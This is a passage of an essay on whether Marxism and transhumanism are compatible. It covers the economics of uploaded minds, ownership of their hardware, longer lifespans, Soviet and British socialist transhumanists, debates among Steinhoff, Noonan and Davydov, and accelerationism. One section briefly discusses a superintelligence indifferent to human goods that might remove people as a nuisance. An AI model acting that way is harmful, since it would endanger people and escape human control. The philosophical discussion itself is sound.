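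Human workers have been able to raise their pay well above survival level partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. A copy of an uploaded worker would be ready in minutes, so uploading might push wages down to the survival level that Malthus predicted.

Copies of an uploaded worker could try to organise, and they might trust one another more than strangers would. But a single strike-breaker would be enough to defeat them, because the employer could copy her as often as necessary.

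Common ownership of the computers would solve only part of this problem. The low wages come from private ownership and competition, but easy copying would cause trouble in any society. Suppose a public fund shared $1 billion a day among ten million uploads, so that each received $100. If every upload made one copy, each would receive $50, and after another round of copying, $25. A socialist society of uploads would therefore also need rules about who may copy themselves.

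The human programmer could suffer the same loss without uploading. Companies can already run many copies of one AI program, and a program that did her work equally well for $2 an hour would lower her wage just as far. With uploading, the worker paid $2 an hour would also be a person who remembered earning $40.

### The pattern and the person

The programmer example is based on the assumption that a copy of her mind would be her, or at least somebody very like her. Kurzweil's theory of identity supports this assumption because it treats a person as a pattern that a machine could reproduce. Popowich objects that this theory leaves out other people.

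Popowich takes four theories of identity from the philosopher Susan Schneider: a person might be a soul, a continuous chain of memories and thoughts, a material brain, or an illusion. He criticizes all four for locating the self inside a single individual. He calls this assumption bourgeois-liberal, referring to the political theory in which separate individuals exist first and then agree to form a society.

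Marx, by contrast, wrote in the *Grundrisse* that a human being can become an individual "only in the midst of society". Popowich develops this idea through the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno, whose main example is language. Children are born among people who already share a language, and they learn to say "I" in it. On this view, relations with others produce the "I", and it does not exist before them.

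Popowich concludes that transhumanists who ignore this are bound to repeat the "isolated, alienated individualism of bourgeois society". He finds the same fault in J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, who imagined in 1929 that people would wire their brains together into a "compound brain" and share feelings and memories. Popowich argues that Bernal only imagined connecting minds that were already complete, as if loneliness were a technical problem.

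Popowich's view can help explain what copying a person would leave out. If the programmer is married and copies herself, two people will have the same memories of the wedding, but there will be only one husband. A scanner could duplicate everything in her head but not her marriage, her job or her place in a family, because those also depend on other people. Someone would have to decide which of the two has a claim to them, and the pattern alone would not determine the answer.

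That is a good argument against treating a person as nothing but a pattern, but not against uploading. An upload would still have the language and habits she learned from others. She could keep her friends, and her husband could upload himself too. Popowich's objection would also apply to a publicly owned computer if its users thought of themselves as self-sufficient minds, so he is criticising a theory of the person more than a machine or its owner. He does not reject technology in general, and he wants Marxists to develop their own transhumanism.

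Ross goes further and denies that the copy would be the person. He thinks engineers who hope to lift a mind out of its body are repeating René Descartes's division between a thinking substance and a mere body, with "pattern" in place of "soul". Following the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, he compares consciousness to a flea on a donkey's head. The flea believes it is steering, but the donkey's own drives decide where to go. On this view, engineers who copied conscious thought into a robot would have copied only the flea, and the person would still die with the body.

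The comparison works against plans to copy only conscious reasoning. It is much weaker against the whole brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, because a model of every cell would include the parts of the brain that produce hunger, anger and fear. A defender could also add a simulated body. Ross would probably answer that drives belong to living things, but he accepts that some future inorganic being might have them. So his objection depends on how complete the copy is, and common ownership would make no difference to it.

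### Who could switch the upload off?

Even a perfect copy of a mind would need a computer to run on, and somebody would own that computer. *Exploited in immortality* (Hurtado Hurtado, 2023) begins with a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem in which a company repeatedly repairs an injured man with artificial parts until his whole body is artificial. He cannot pay the bill and refuses to return the parts because he would die without them, so the company asks a court for ownership of him.

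Hurtado Hurtado uses the story to introduce a Marx-inspired critique of what he calls techno-capitalism, in which companies profit from advanced digital and biological technology. He identifies three harmful tendencies in which companies turn new parts of life into things to sell, estrange people from their own bodies and minds, and make people's lives serve private accumulation. All three could apply to an upload. Her memories would sit on a company's machines, she would have no body except what the company supplied, and she would stop existing if she fell behind on her payments.

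Wage workers can at least choose among employers, and tenants can move out when the rent doubles. An upload might not be able to leave if the company storing her data refused to transfer it to a competitor. She would then have to accept whatever terms the company set.

Companies already sell something a little like uploading. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the anthropologist Tamara Kneese has documented that many technology companies and start-ups now work to keep people's profiles, avatars and conversations going after death. Tacity's *The Immortality of Capital* (2025) discusses AI systems that imitate dead people from their digital traces. A journalist interviewed one that imitated Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school. The essay calls such products a form of primitive accumulation, Marx's term for the often violent process by which the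 first capitalists acquired their property, as when English landowners drove peasants off common land.

The comparison fits cases where a company takes a dead person's messages without asking anyone, but not the Oliver case, because his own parents wanted the imitation. Such a system is also not an upload. It produces sentences that resemble a person's, and nobody thinks it contained a copy of Oliver's mind. The real questions are who owns the messages, who may license the voice, and what happens to a grieving family when the subscription ends. Inheritance and privacy law could settle most of these without any change in the mode of production.

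The anthropologist Jennifer Huberman (2020), in *Ancestors and Avatars*, compares mind cloning with an older way of outliving death, living on as an ancestor. She asks what conditions make a particular kind of immortality conceivable and desirable. The comparison suggests that ancestors live on because their descendants remember and honour them, while an upload would depend on someone continuing to pay for the electricity to run it.

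It would help if a society ran computers for uploads as a public service and gave every upload a legal right to keep running. But uploads would then depend on the government that controlled the computers, and an official could pause, edit or delete a dissident without sending the police. Hurtado Hurtado's objection is to companies, but a similar one would apply to any single owner, public or private. Letting uploads keep copies of themselves in several places under different authorities would partly address this.

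Attempts at uploading might cause harm before they produced a mind worth owning. In *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture*, Mark Carrigan points to a passage in Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* about how trial and error could create thousands or millions of simulated minds with faulty senses, which would probably suffer horribly before somebody turned them off. Carrigan finds it striking that such outcomes could appear to be a mere implementation detail. Private companies racing each other might take less care than a public laboratory, but a public laboratory would also have to make its first attempts on somebody. This seems to be the strongest objection to uploading itself, and it does not depend on Marx's ideas.

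### A life with no assignable limit

Indefinite lifespan raises fewer puzzles about identity than mind uploading, because a woman who lived to 300 would be the same woman in the same body. The idea also has a respectable precedent on the political left. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of a book he wrote while hiding from France's revolutionary government, the Marquis de Condorcet argued that people could forecast their future from the results of their history. He expected progress in medicine, food and housing to lengthen life until only unusual accidents or a very slow decay would end it. He thought no one could set a limit on how long people might live, but he did not expect them to become immortal.

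Condorcet did not think science would do this alone. In *Marxist Transhumanism?*, the philosopher Jeff Noonan (2021) explains that Condorcet expected it to happen once people had overthrown monarchical and colonial tyranny and could turn their energies to wealth and knowledge. Condorcet also looked forward to greater equality between and within nations. Marxists can accept nearly all of this.

The 20th-century Marxists Theodor Adorno, Max Horkheimer and Herbert Marcuse, who were colleagues, argued at different times that people would not be completely free or rid of misery until they had overcome death. Adorno thought that any Marxist approach fails if it does not deal adequately with death. Marcuse was also suspicious of philosophers who gave death a higher meaning, because a population that regards death as noble is easier to rule. In *Western Marxism and Death*, Roland Boer (2011) criticises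 later writers for avoiding the subject and goes back to Adorno, Horkheimer and Ernst Bloch.

Noonan disagrees with these three in *The Debate on Immortality* (2016), which the editors of the New Proposals issue cite as a Marxist critique of transhumanism. He thinks they would have changed their minds if they had lived to see scientists working on the problem. He argues that the same self-centred concern with money and personal advantage that the three diagnosed as a sickness of capitalism now drives the scientific struggle against death. He also concludes that people can live free and meaningful lives only if those lives are finite.

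There is evidence for his claim about motives. *Technology defeating death* (Chiodo, 2026) describes Bryan Johnson, a millionaire who spends around $2 million a year to slow his own ageing, takes more than 100 pills a day and sells food and pills to people who want to slow theirs. Chiodo argues that such people treat victory over ageing as the highest form of personal success. Jeff Bezos has funded one company that aims to reverse ageing, and Google founded another that aims to delay it. But a daughter who wants a cure for her father's dementia isn't thinking of her own advantage, and the cure would work equally well whatever its inventor wanted.

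Noonan's claim about meaning would apply in any society, so it is an objection to the technology. Its weakness is that people who stopped ageing would still die eventually. If their risk of dying from accidents, violence or disease stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, they would live for about another 1,000 years on average, and half would be dead within about 693. They would still have to choose what to do first and lose people they loved. Life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and few people think their lives mean less than their great-grandparents' did. Noonan would need to show why a much longer finite life would be too long. His argument is more convincing against literal immortality, which neither Condorcet nor Kurzweil promised.

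In his later article, Noonan calls the demand to become God a "phantasm of the bourgeois ego", the illusion that things have value only while one is there to value them. In his view, people in a socialist society would care about a world that continues without them. This seems a fair criticism of someone who can't bear the thought of a future without himself, but it doesn't apply to people who want more years to see what their grandchildren make of the world.

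### Who would live longer, and who would work longer?

Unequal access is the most familiar objection. Hurtado Hurtado cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who thought that survival technologies would let the rich and powerful live longer than everyone else and give them a better chance of "colonising the future". Longer lives would give their wealth more time to compound. A £1 million fortune growing by 4% a year reaches about £3.2 million after 30 years and £359 million after 150. Rich families can already keep wealth together for generations, but heirs divide it, waste it and sometimes pay tax on it. An owner who did not die would avoid all three. Governments that rely on inheritance tax would have to tax the wealth of the living instead.

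Defenders of the market reply that rich buyers pay for the early, expensive versions, after which prices fall. Noonan cites a version of this argument by Joseph Jackson, and Kurzweil also trusts free markets to develop technology that serves human values. Mobile phones did get cheaper this way, but people who can't afford a treatment for ageing may die before its price drops. If a patent keeps the price high for 20 years, somebody who is 75 when the treatment goes on sale will probably not live to buy it. Longevity organisations seem aware of the problem, since several promise to make the treatment available to all. Chiodo asks how much of this promise is humanitarian and how much is marketing.

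If everyone could afford the treatment, a second objection would be that employers and governments might want people to spend the extra years working. Insilico, one of the companies Chiodo lists, aims "to extend healthy productive longevity". The phrase may be innocent, but "productive" could imply work rather than retirement.

Suppose a chairmaker works from 20 to 67 and dies at 85. She works for 47 years and is retired for 18. A treatment then gives her 30 more healthy years. If the government leaves the pension age alone, she has 48 years of retirement. If it raises the pension age to keep the same ratio of work to retirement, she works until almost 89 and gets only about eight of the extra years for herself. If she produces £80 of surplus value a day, as in the chair factory, and works 250 days a year, her nearly 22 extra years of work would bring the owner about £430,000.

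In Marx's theory, employers could also gain from longer lives without lengthening the working day. Part of the value of labour-power is the cost of raising and training the worker. If society spreads the cost of her first 20 years over 69 years of work instead of 47, a day of her labour-power becomes cheaper to produce, and her wage may fall.

She would object to the pension rule and the wage, since the treatment would still give her 30 more years of life. Many people also like their work and might choose to continue. Marx measured freedom by the time people have at their own disposal, and a society could choose to use the extra years so that everyone worked fewer hours throughout a longer life.

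The objection that indefinite lifespans would mean endless working lives also conflicts with the fear that AGI will make workers unnecessary. Employers who had no use for a chairmaker of 30 would be unlikely to keep employing her until she was 89. If AGI came first, someone would have to pay to keep her alive for so long, and those who controlled the money might find that expensive. Critics who expect both need to say which they expect first.

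### Endless accumulation and endless life

Some critics see a deeper likeness between capitalism and the wish not to die. In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx contrasted two ways of using money. A carpenter who sells a chair to buy bread has what he wants once he has eaten. An owner who spends £1,000 to get £1,100 can keep accumulating with no natural end, because he can turn the £1,100 into £1,210 in the same way.

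Sandy Hager's *Capital as Death Denial* (2023) connects this endlessness with attitudes to death, and ranks societies by how far they deny death. Archaic gift economies rank low because their people regularly gave away or destroyed their surplus in rituals involving the dead, which prevented anyone from accumulating wealth or power. Capitalism ranks high because owners routinely reinvest the surplus for profit. On this view, a fortune that keeps growing offers its owner a kind of endless life, and a treatment for ageing would offer the same thing more directly.

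The likeness is suggestive, but it doesn't show that capitalism produced the wish for a longer life. Chiodo herself traces that wish to precapitalist societies. Taoists in classical China practised breathing, diet and exercise in the hope of earthly immortality, and Roger Bacon argued in the 13th century that the shortening of human life since the time of Methuselah was an accident that people might remedy. She also finds that most ancient Western philosophers accepted death, and that the idea of defeating it through science and technology became strong only with the Enlightenment. Capitalism can't explain the origin of the wish, though it may explain why people now pursue a longer life as a product and a personal achievement.

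### Would public provision answer the objections?

The techno-progressive James Hughes looks to public institutions to secure equal access to enhancement. A health service that gave everyone the treatment for ageing would almost completely answer the objection about unequal access within one country, though poorer countries would need help. Together with a decent pension law, it would also answer most of the objection about longer working lives. Marxists have reason to welcome both measures, and both seem possible under capitalism, since many capitalist countries already provide vaccines and pensions in this way.

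Ross's objection is harder to satisfy. He predicts that Marxists may one day celebrate equal access to enhancement and freedom from work without noticing that they are still creating value for capital. He wants people to keep technology out of their bodies for as long as it "retains the character of capital". Taken literally, this rule would deny a diabetic an insulin pump and a heart patient a pacemaker, since companies make both for profit. A better rule would let patients accept such devices while insisting that they or a public body control the software and data. Ross seems to object mainly to ownership, since he allows that the wish for a transhuman state would be "an entirely new question" if people separated technology from capital.

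He also suspects, following Nietzsche, that a being without pain or boredom would be tame and diminished, and common ownership would not remove this complaint. Noonan values human need because it gives people reasons to care for one another. People do form close bonds through hardship, but nobody leaves a child's leukaemia untreated to preserve the family's opportunities for care. Illness and the decline of old age would hurt people under socialism as much as under capitalism. Curing them would still leave people dependent on others for food, company and affection. Noonan quotes Marx's remark that love which evokes no love in return is "a misfortune", and people who did not age could still suffer it.

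Neither public provision nor common ownership would solve the shortage of room for new people. If people live to 80, a country of 70 million can have about 875,000 births a year without its population growing. If they lived for 1,000 years, it could have 70,000. Each couple could still have two children, but fewer than 2 people in 100 would be under 18, compared with more than 22 in 100 if everyone lived to 80. Very old people would outnumber the young in every election and could hold most of the posts that young people want. Marx complained in 1852 that the tradition of dead generations weighs "like a nightmare" on the living. In a society without ageing, those generations would still be alive. The associated producers whom Marx expected to run the economy would have to decide together how many children to have and how long anyone may keep a job.

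## Can one be both a Marxist and a transhumanist?

Plenty of people have been both. Several of the best-known early writers who hoped that science would remake the human body were socialists, and some of today's transhumanists belong to the Democratic Socialists of America. It is less clear whether the two sets of beliefs are compatible. They fit together fairly well when transhumanists want only healthier bodies and longer lives, but start to conflict when transhumanists also want some minds to become so much more capable than others that ordinary people's work and votes stop mattering.

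### Socialists who wanted a new human being

The oldest writer in this tradition, Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), was a Moscow librarian and devout Christian, not a Marxist. He founded what later writers called Russian cosmism, the belief that humanity has a task in the universe. He wanted people to use science to abolish death and bring all their ancestors back to life. According to Maidansky and Biryukov's *Remolding the Human* (2021), he thought nobody could be truly free while even one of their cells came from nature and not from their own labour. He wanted universal brotherhood and rejected the society around him, which put him close to the communists. But on the philosopher Boris Groys's reading, Fyodorov would have considered Marx's communism a form of exploitation too, because the living would enjoy what the dead had worked for.

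Soviet scientists and philosophers took up parts of this vision. *A Marxist Transhumanism?* (Armesilla Conde, 2021) lists the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky among communists who could count as Marxist transhumanists. Vernadsky is a poor example, because he helped lead a liberal party before the revolution and never joined the communists. The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov is a better one. In his *Cosmology of the Spirit*, he imagined that humankind might one day sacrifice itself to save the universe from heat death.

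The Marxist physician and philosopher Alexander Bogdanov helped to found the Bolshevik party before Lenin forced him out. In his novel *Red Star* (1908), communists on Mars exchange blood to keep one another young, and in 1926 he set up an institute for blood transfusion in Moscow to try this out. He died two years later, after exchanging blood with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis. His method for delaying old age was unusual because each person needed a comrade's blood.

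Leon Trotsky went further in *Literature and Revolution* (1924). Steinhoff (2021) quotes its forecast at length in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*. Trotsky expected people under communism to gain conscious control of their breathing, circulation, digestion and reproduction, "within necessary limits". They would then use artificial selection and training on themselves to produce a "higher social biologic type". The Bolsheviks wanted to replace a blind market with a plan, and heredity seemed to Trotsky just as blind. He thought that people who had stopped submitting to God, kings and capital would not submit to their genes either.

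Steinhoff admits that Trotsky does not speak for Marxists in general, but the hope for a "new man" was widespread. In 1930 the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky predicted that a liberated humanity would change its own biological organisation. In practice he relied on teaching. Maidansky and Biryukov report that he asked to work with deaf-blind children, whose development depends almost wholly on their teachers. In 1963 Alexander Meshcheryakov, a later member of Vygotsky's school of psychology, opened a boarding school for about 50 such children in Zagorsk. Ilyenkov worked there and concluded that a child without sight or hearing could reach the highest level of mental development. Soviet writers therefore meant very different things by the new man, from artificial selection to the kind of teaching done in Zagorsk.

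In Britain, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in *Daedalus* (1923) that women would stop bearing children and that laboratories would grow them instead. In a passage that Popowich quotes in the New Proposals issue, Haldane has an imaginary student of the future write in an essay that, without this change, civilisation would have collapsed because of the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Haldane was not yet a communist when he wrote this. Armesilla Conde dates his party membership to 1942.

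J. D. Bernal was already a communist when he published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. He expected people to live in space and replace most of their bodies with machinery. He also thought humanity might split in two, with the transformed minority leaving for space and everyone else staying on Earth in something like a well-run human zoo. The prospect of a division deeper than any class division Marx described did not put him off.

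Popowich links eugenics to capitalist logic, arguing that employers want interchangeable workers and have no use for people who differ from the average. Trotsky's forecast complicates this view, because he wanted selection in a society without employers. A planning committee that decides which traits people need could do as much harm as a company. The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes suggests that the left gave up such ideas after the Nazis put eugenics into practice. Marxists who want to revive the tradition need to explain who would do the selecting and whether people could refuse, since Trotsky's forecast did not answer either question.

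### The turn to the market

Around 1990 Max More and his circle, the Extropians, took up many of the same hopes without the socialism. Entropy is the tendency of things to run down, and they named themselves after its opposite, which they called "extropy". Armesilla Conde describes their outlook as a blend of utilitarianism, optimism about the future and faith in free markets as the best way to get there. Steinhoff noted in 2014 that More had since moved from free-market anarchism towards liberal democracy. But the editors of the New Proposals issue think the Extropians, and then Kurzweil, gave recent transhumanism its strongly pro-capitalist character.

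The World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998, was a liberal democratic body. In the 2007 survey of its members, 47% of respondents were on the left and 64% described themselves as secular or atheist. The survey covered only one organisation, almost twenty years ago, but it shows that many transhumanists did not share the Extropians' politics. "Left" could mean a moderate social democrat as well as a communist, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 47% wanted to end private ownership of companies.

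Armesilla Conde sorts transhumanists into seven currents, from techno-progressives to an Italian fascist group who call themselves overhumanists. He finds that none of them questions the relation between owners and wage workers, and therefore calls the mainstream "transcapitalism". Riccardo Campa, who chaired the Italian transhumanist association, came closest to an exception. In 2008 he said that if markets did not deliver, people should consider socialising the key sectors. Campa treated common ownership as a fallback, whereas Marxists aim for it. Still, his position shows that a transhumanist can give up the market and remain a transhumanist.

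### Steinhoff's case for combining them

Contributors to the New Proposals issue disagree about whether Marxists should share any transhumanist goals. Lachlan Ross fears that capital would absorb uploaded people, while two others recommend xenofeminism, a feminist form of accelerationism. Steinhoff has made the fullest case for combining Marxism and transhumanism, in two articles.

In the 2014 article, Steinhoff finds three parallels between Marxists and transhumanists. Both are mostly materialists who think that liberation requires technology. Marx held that nobody could abolish slavery without the steam engine and the spinning machine, and Bostrom wants to change our physical situation where others recommend meditation. Both also think that human nature changes and that people change it themselves. Finally, both distrust appeals to what is natural. Marxists call a social arrangement "reified"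 when people mistake it for a fact of nature, and Steinhoff suggests that death could become reified too. For example, a death from smallpox was bad luck before vaccination, but once a vaccine existed, many of the remaining deaths resulted from decisions about who would get it.

Steinhoff also tells transhumanists that enhancement will not make people equal in a class society. If a poor fisherman in Newfoundland and the chief executive of a multinational both received much longer lives, the fisherman would still depend on a dwindling fishery and the executive would still live on other people's surplus labour. He tells Marxists to watch for technologies that might weaken capitalism, such as the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that could build almost any object from raw materials. He doubts that companies would sell assemblers, because they would be selling off the means of production.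 This argument is unconvincing, since companies already sell one another lathes and robots. An owner would more likely sell the assembler and charge for the designs, a possibility Steinhoff also raises.

The 2021 article goes further and claims that Marxists are already committed to transhumanism, whether or not they know it. Steinhoff starts from the Italian scholar Sebastiano Timpanaro, who complained in the 1970s that his fellow Marxists ignored illness, old age and death. Some had claimed that people under communism would feel so much at one with society that they would no longer mind dying. Timpanaro replied that the same reasoning would excuse capitalism, since the poor could equally learn not to mind being poor. He wanted Marxists to count illness, old age and death as "nature's oppression of man". But he thought medicine could only reduce this suffering, and he dismissed the idea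 of completely overcoming the body's frailty as science fiction.

The British philosopher Kate Soper objected in 1979 that nobody meets nature in a pure form. Everyone dies, but how and when they die depends on their society. Steinhoff applies her point to the future, arguing that if social conditions have always shaped ageing and death, nobody can say which parts of them will still exist in 500 years. A Marxist who declares the present human body permanent therefore makes the mistake that Marx found in economists who considered the market permanent.

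This is a good answer to Timpanaro, who drew his line roughly where the medicine of his time ended. But Steinhoff needs more to show that Marxists must be transhumanists. Someone can agree that ageing may be curable and still want society to spend the next fifty years on malaria and housing. Soper's point also doesn't make death avoidable, since a famine victim and a woman of 95 both die, even though social conditions make their deaths very different.

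Steinhoff also follows Trotsky and Timpanaro in placing nature beside capital and religion as an enemy of humanity. The comparison fails because landlords gain from rent and will fight to keep it, while nobody gains in that way from a failing kidney. Marx's theory of class struggle explains much about landlords, but it doesn't explain how to treat disease. Steinhoff says that Marxists should not ignore ecology, but calling nature an enemy makes ecology harder to take into account, because nature includes the soil and climate people depend on as well as the diseases they suffer from.

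### Marx's "inorganic body"

Maidansky and Biryukov base their case on Marx's remark in the 1844 manuscripts that nature is man's "inorganic body". They take this to mean that every person has two bodies. One is flesh, and people make the other from the things around them, which come to hold their skills, habits, laws and language. A carpenter's bench and chisels belong to the second body, as does the trade an apprentice learns by using them.

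On this view, there is no fixed biological essence to protect. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that human rights rest on a shared human nature, which genetic engineering might destroy. Maidansky and Biryukov answer that labour, which straightened the spine and turned the forelimb into a hand, has been remaking human nature all along. They describe the body as a violin that social relations play.

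If a carpenter's chisel is already part of her, an implant is only a tool that sits closer, and a Marxist has no reason in principle to object to it. But the same idea weakens the case for implants. Over the past 10,000 years people became much more powerful while their bodies changed very little, because they improved their tools, the second body. A carpenter with an electric saw does not need a stronger arm. Maidansky and Biryukov also call human nature entirely social, while Marx, in the same manuscripts, described people as suffering and limited creatures, like animals and plants. Steinhoff builds his argument on that description, so the two defences of a Marxist transhumanism start from different accounts of what a human being is.

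Maidansky and Biryukov do not rule out immortality, but they advise Marxists not to seek it yet. The division of labour has turned most people into narrow specialists, and they see no merit in making such underdeveloped people immortal. They want people first to learn the general principles behind all kinds of work, which Vygotsky thought would become possible only in highly automated industry. They also ask transhumanists what kind of personality they would like to "catapult into eternity". The question is fair to ask a billionaire who plans to live for ever, but it is a strange reason to withhold a medicine. Longer lives might help, since a chairmaker with thirty more healthy years would have time to learn other trades.

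Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus electrification, and Armesilla Conde proposes "soviets plus immortality". He argues that transhumanists who want to carry out their plans in full must become Marxists, because under private ownership a small minority would improve themselves and keep everyone else as workers with cheaper implants. His evidence is a list of investors in anti-ageing research, including Peter Thiel and Larry Ellison, which does show who pays for much of the work. Lenin had a plan to build thirty power stations, but Armesilla Conde says little about how to reach common ownership, beyond expecting the contradictions of transcapitalism to prepare the way.

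### Noonan's case against

Noonan accepts that Marx and the transhumanists both see people as able to transform themselves, but he argues, for three reasons, that no one can combine their aims.

Noonan argues that politics exists because people need things and there is not enough to satisfy everyone at once, so somebody has to decide which needs come first. The philosopher John Rawls, following David Hume, called such conditions "the circumstances of justice". Socialism is a proposal about who should decide and how. Noonan thinks the real goal of transhumanists is a disembodied superintelligence that could bring whatever it wanted into existence by thinking of it. Such a being would have nothing to distribute. It would end exploitation, but only because no human society would be left in which people could exploit one another. Socialism would become irrelevant, along with liberalism and every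 other political theory.

His next reason is that he expects a superintelligence of this kind to take longer than decades to emerge, and probably longer than centuries. He writes that people struggle for a better tomorrow, not for a better world in 100,000 years. Anyone who put the distant goal first would want technology to grow without interruption and come to see strikes and revolutions as "noise".

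Noonan concedes that Steinhoff could accept both points and still reply that, if the distant goal were good for people, a socialist society might be the best way to prepare for it. Noonan therefore adds that a superintelligence would have no reason to care about human goods, because what is good for a being depends on its needs and powers, and a superintelligence's would be nothing like ours. He cites Bostrom, who thinks such a machine might care more about mathematics than about human pleasures, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares its arrival to contact between technologically advanced societies and weaker ones. At best it would be indifferent to people, and at worst it would remove them as a nuisance.

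All three reasons rest on Noonan's view that mutual need is the basis of care. If I feel bound to help a sick neighbour, her need is a claim on my time, and I have to put my own plans aside. Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* that wealth in a socialist society would be the totality of human needs, and Noonan takes this to mean that needs connect people to one another and to nature. A being without needs would have no such ties, so Noonan regards the attempt to escape need as tantamount to euthanasia for humanity.

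He therefore argues that socialists should accept only technologies that leave intact the organic needs on which social bonds depend, and that leave people something to do for themselves. He allows vaccines, new treatments and longer lives, and sets no maximum age. He expects that people would eventually decide that they had had their fair share of life and make room for others.

Noonan's limit rules out much less than his tone suggests. A 150-year-old woman with perfect health and an excellent memory would pass his test, because she would still have needed parents and teachers and would still need friends, food and a home. An implant that halved her need for sleep would probably pass too. So by his own principles he could accept most of what the World Transhumanist Association asked for.

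### Does every transhumanist want a godlike machine?

Noonan avoids this conclusion by counting only the "maximalist program", the complete escape from human limits, as transhumanism. He says that anyone who wants less is really a humanist. But Huxley called for much less in his founding essay, and Max More does not tie transhumanism to any particular prediction. Steinhoff knows of no transhumanists who seek perfection apart from Kurzweil and some religious groups, such as the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Most of the others expect enhanced people to have limits of their own, and probably new ways to suffer. Maidansky and Biryukov propose the fairer rule of judging any programme by its best version. Marxists have reason to like that rule, since their critics have often treated Stalin's Soviet Union as the only real Marxism.

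Noonan argues in his defence that moderate transhumanists are inconsistent. If they recognise no limit to improvement, they have no place to stop and ought to want the Singularity. This argument has some force against More, who wants intelligent life to evolve beyond its human form and names no end point. But people can judge changes one at a time. Someone can take a drug that prevents dementia and refuse an operation that would remove her need for friends. Even Bostrom, whom Noonan cites as a maximalist, wants to preserve the features of human nature that contribute to self-development and to certain kinds of relationships. Noonan reasons the same way when he allows life to lengthen without a preset limit and would stop only where a change damaged what he values.

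His argument therefore counts against Kurzweil's most religious claims and against anyone who wants machines to replace humanity. A Marxist can accept it and still join Hughes in demanding enhancement for everyone.

### Is superintelligence centuries away?

Noonan published his estimate of the time scale before ChatGPT existed, and it has aged badly. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045, and in 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might already have arrived. Noonan meant a godlike being that turns thoughts directly into things. Nothing the AI companies have built resembles one, and the laws of physics may rule it out. But a machine would matter to politics if it merely surpassed people at intellectual work, and such a machine could be only years away.

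Plans in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI show that people are already fighting over it on the time scale of ordinary parliamentary politics. Noonan's second reason therefore doesn't apply to superintelligent AI, because the struggle over who controls it, or whether anyone builds it, concerns the near future.

The shorter time scale also weakens his claim that superintelligence would end politics. A machine that thinks better than people would still need chips, land and electricity. Because these would remain scarce, people would still have to decide who owns them and whether a new power station supplies a data centre or a town.

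Noonan's fear that a superintelligence would not care about human goods becomes more urgent, because an indifferent machine could then harm people alive now. He overstates his case when he says there are no grounds to expect concern from a superintelligence, since engineers do try to train their systems to respect human interests. But nobody has shown that they can do this reliably for a machine more capable than themselves. Noonan took this fear from Bostrom and Moravec, so it does not divide Marxists from transhumanists. A Marxist or a transhumanist can campaign for both public treatments against ageing and a ban on superintelligence.

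### A communism of superfluous people

The Russian political theorist Dmitry Davydov accepts most of Steinhoff's parallels but draws the opposite conclusion. *The Transhumanist “Death” of Marxism?* (Davydov 2020) argues that transhumanists threaten communism because they reason from Marxist premises. Marx located human nature in praxis, the conscious activity by which people transform the world and themselves. Engineers who redesign the brain or build thinking machines are engaged in the most ambitious kind of praxis, and many of them have humane motives, such as ending illness and death. A Marxist therefore has no principled grounds for forbidding their work.

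Yet their success would make the communism Marx hoped for pointless. He imagined a society in which people express their individuality in what they create. Davydov thinks that one powerful AI, or a chip that multiplied its users' abilities, would be enough to make most people's creative work absurd, because nobody would have any use for what an ordinary brain could produce. Creative fulfilment would become the privilege of a few, and communism would be a society of "superfluous people".

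Davydov discusses two writers who sensed the danger. The Soviet novelist Ivan Yefremov described a communist future in which people live for almost 200 years, but a hero of his later novel condemns earlier attempts to keep brains alive outside the body or join people to machines, because creatures without love or compassion would want only power. The French philosopher André Gorz hoped for a "communism of knowledge", since people can share knowledge without using it up. He warned against "dead knowledge", which companies store in machines to make human abilities replaceable, and wanted technology to develop in harmony with everyday life. Davydov objects that Gorz never explains who would decide which technologies are harmonious.

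Davydov's claim that ordinary creative work would become absurd rests on a market test of whether anyone would want the product. Marx valued such work as an enjoyment of life, so the objection holds mainly for people such as nurses, who want above all to be useful to others.

He also worries that enhancement would make people's abilities so unequal that a classless society could not last. But Marx's 1875 principle, "from each according to their abilities, to each according to their needs", assumes that some people can do more than others and denies that this entitles them to more, even if they produce ten times as much.

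The principle covers what people receive, but it does not protect their share of power. Suppose 1,000 delegates, each with one vote, meet to plan a region's economy. Ten have implants that let them analyse a 500-page plan in a minute, while the others need two weeks. After a few meetings the ten will be writing all the proposals, and the rest will be approving plans they haven't had time to understand. Nobody has broken a rule or taken any property, but the producers no longer control production. The problem would disappear if all 1,000 had implants, but it would return if an AI wrote the plans.

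Davydov suggests that Marxists may have to give up their belief that the state will wither away after the revolution, because he thinks only a world state could guarantee equal access to enhancement and prevent dangerous experiments. In his 2014 article, Steinhoff warns against concentrating this kind of power. The Soviet party failed to run one country's economy from the centre, with some horrific results, and he fears worse if a small elite took control of nature itself. A world state would concentrate that control. Marxists who want radical enhancement have to accept this risk or show how a society without such a state could stop its most capable people and machines from governing everyone else.

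## How do accelerationists read the same future?

Accelerationists think people should speed up the development of technology, capitalism, or both. The cultural theorist Steven Shaviro sums up the idea in *No Speed Limit* (2015) as "the only way out is the way through". The movement's branches agree on little else, because they want to speed up different things to benefit different people.

Left accelerationists want faster automation under common control, so that everybody can work less. On the right, the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster capitalism and expects nearly everyone to gain through better pay and cheaper goods. Effective accelerationists also want faster capitalism, but for the sake of intelligence in general, whether human or not. The philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism speeds up for its own sake and has only a temporary use for people, and he does not ask who should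 benefit.

Accelerationists all owe something to the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the two asked whether revolutionaries should pull their countries out of the world market or push further in the market's direction, and suggested that they "accelerate the process". As Cunningham recounts in *Radical Philosophy*, the critic Benjamin Noys named the tendency accelerationism in 2010 to attack it. Left-wing writers later took the name for themselves.

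### What left accelerationists propose

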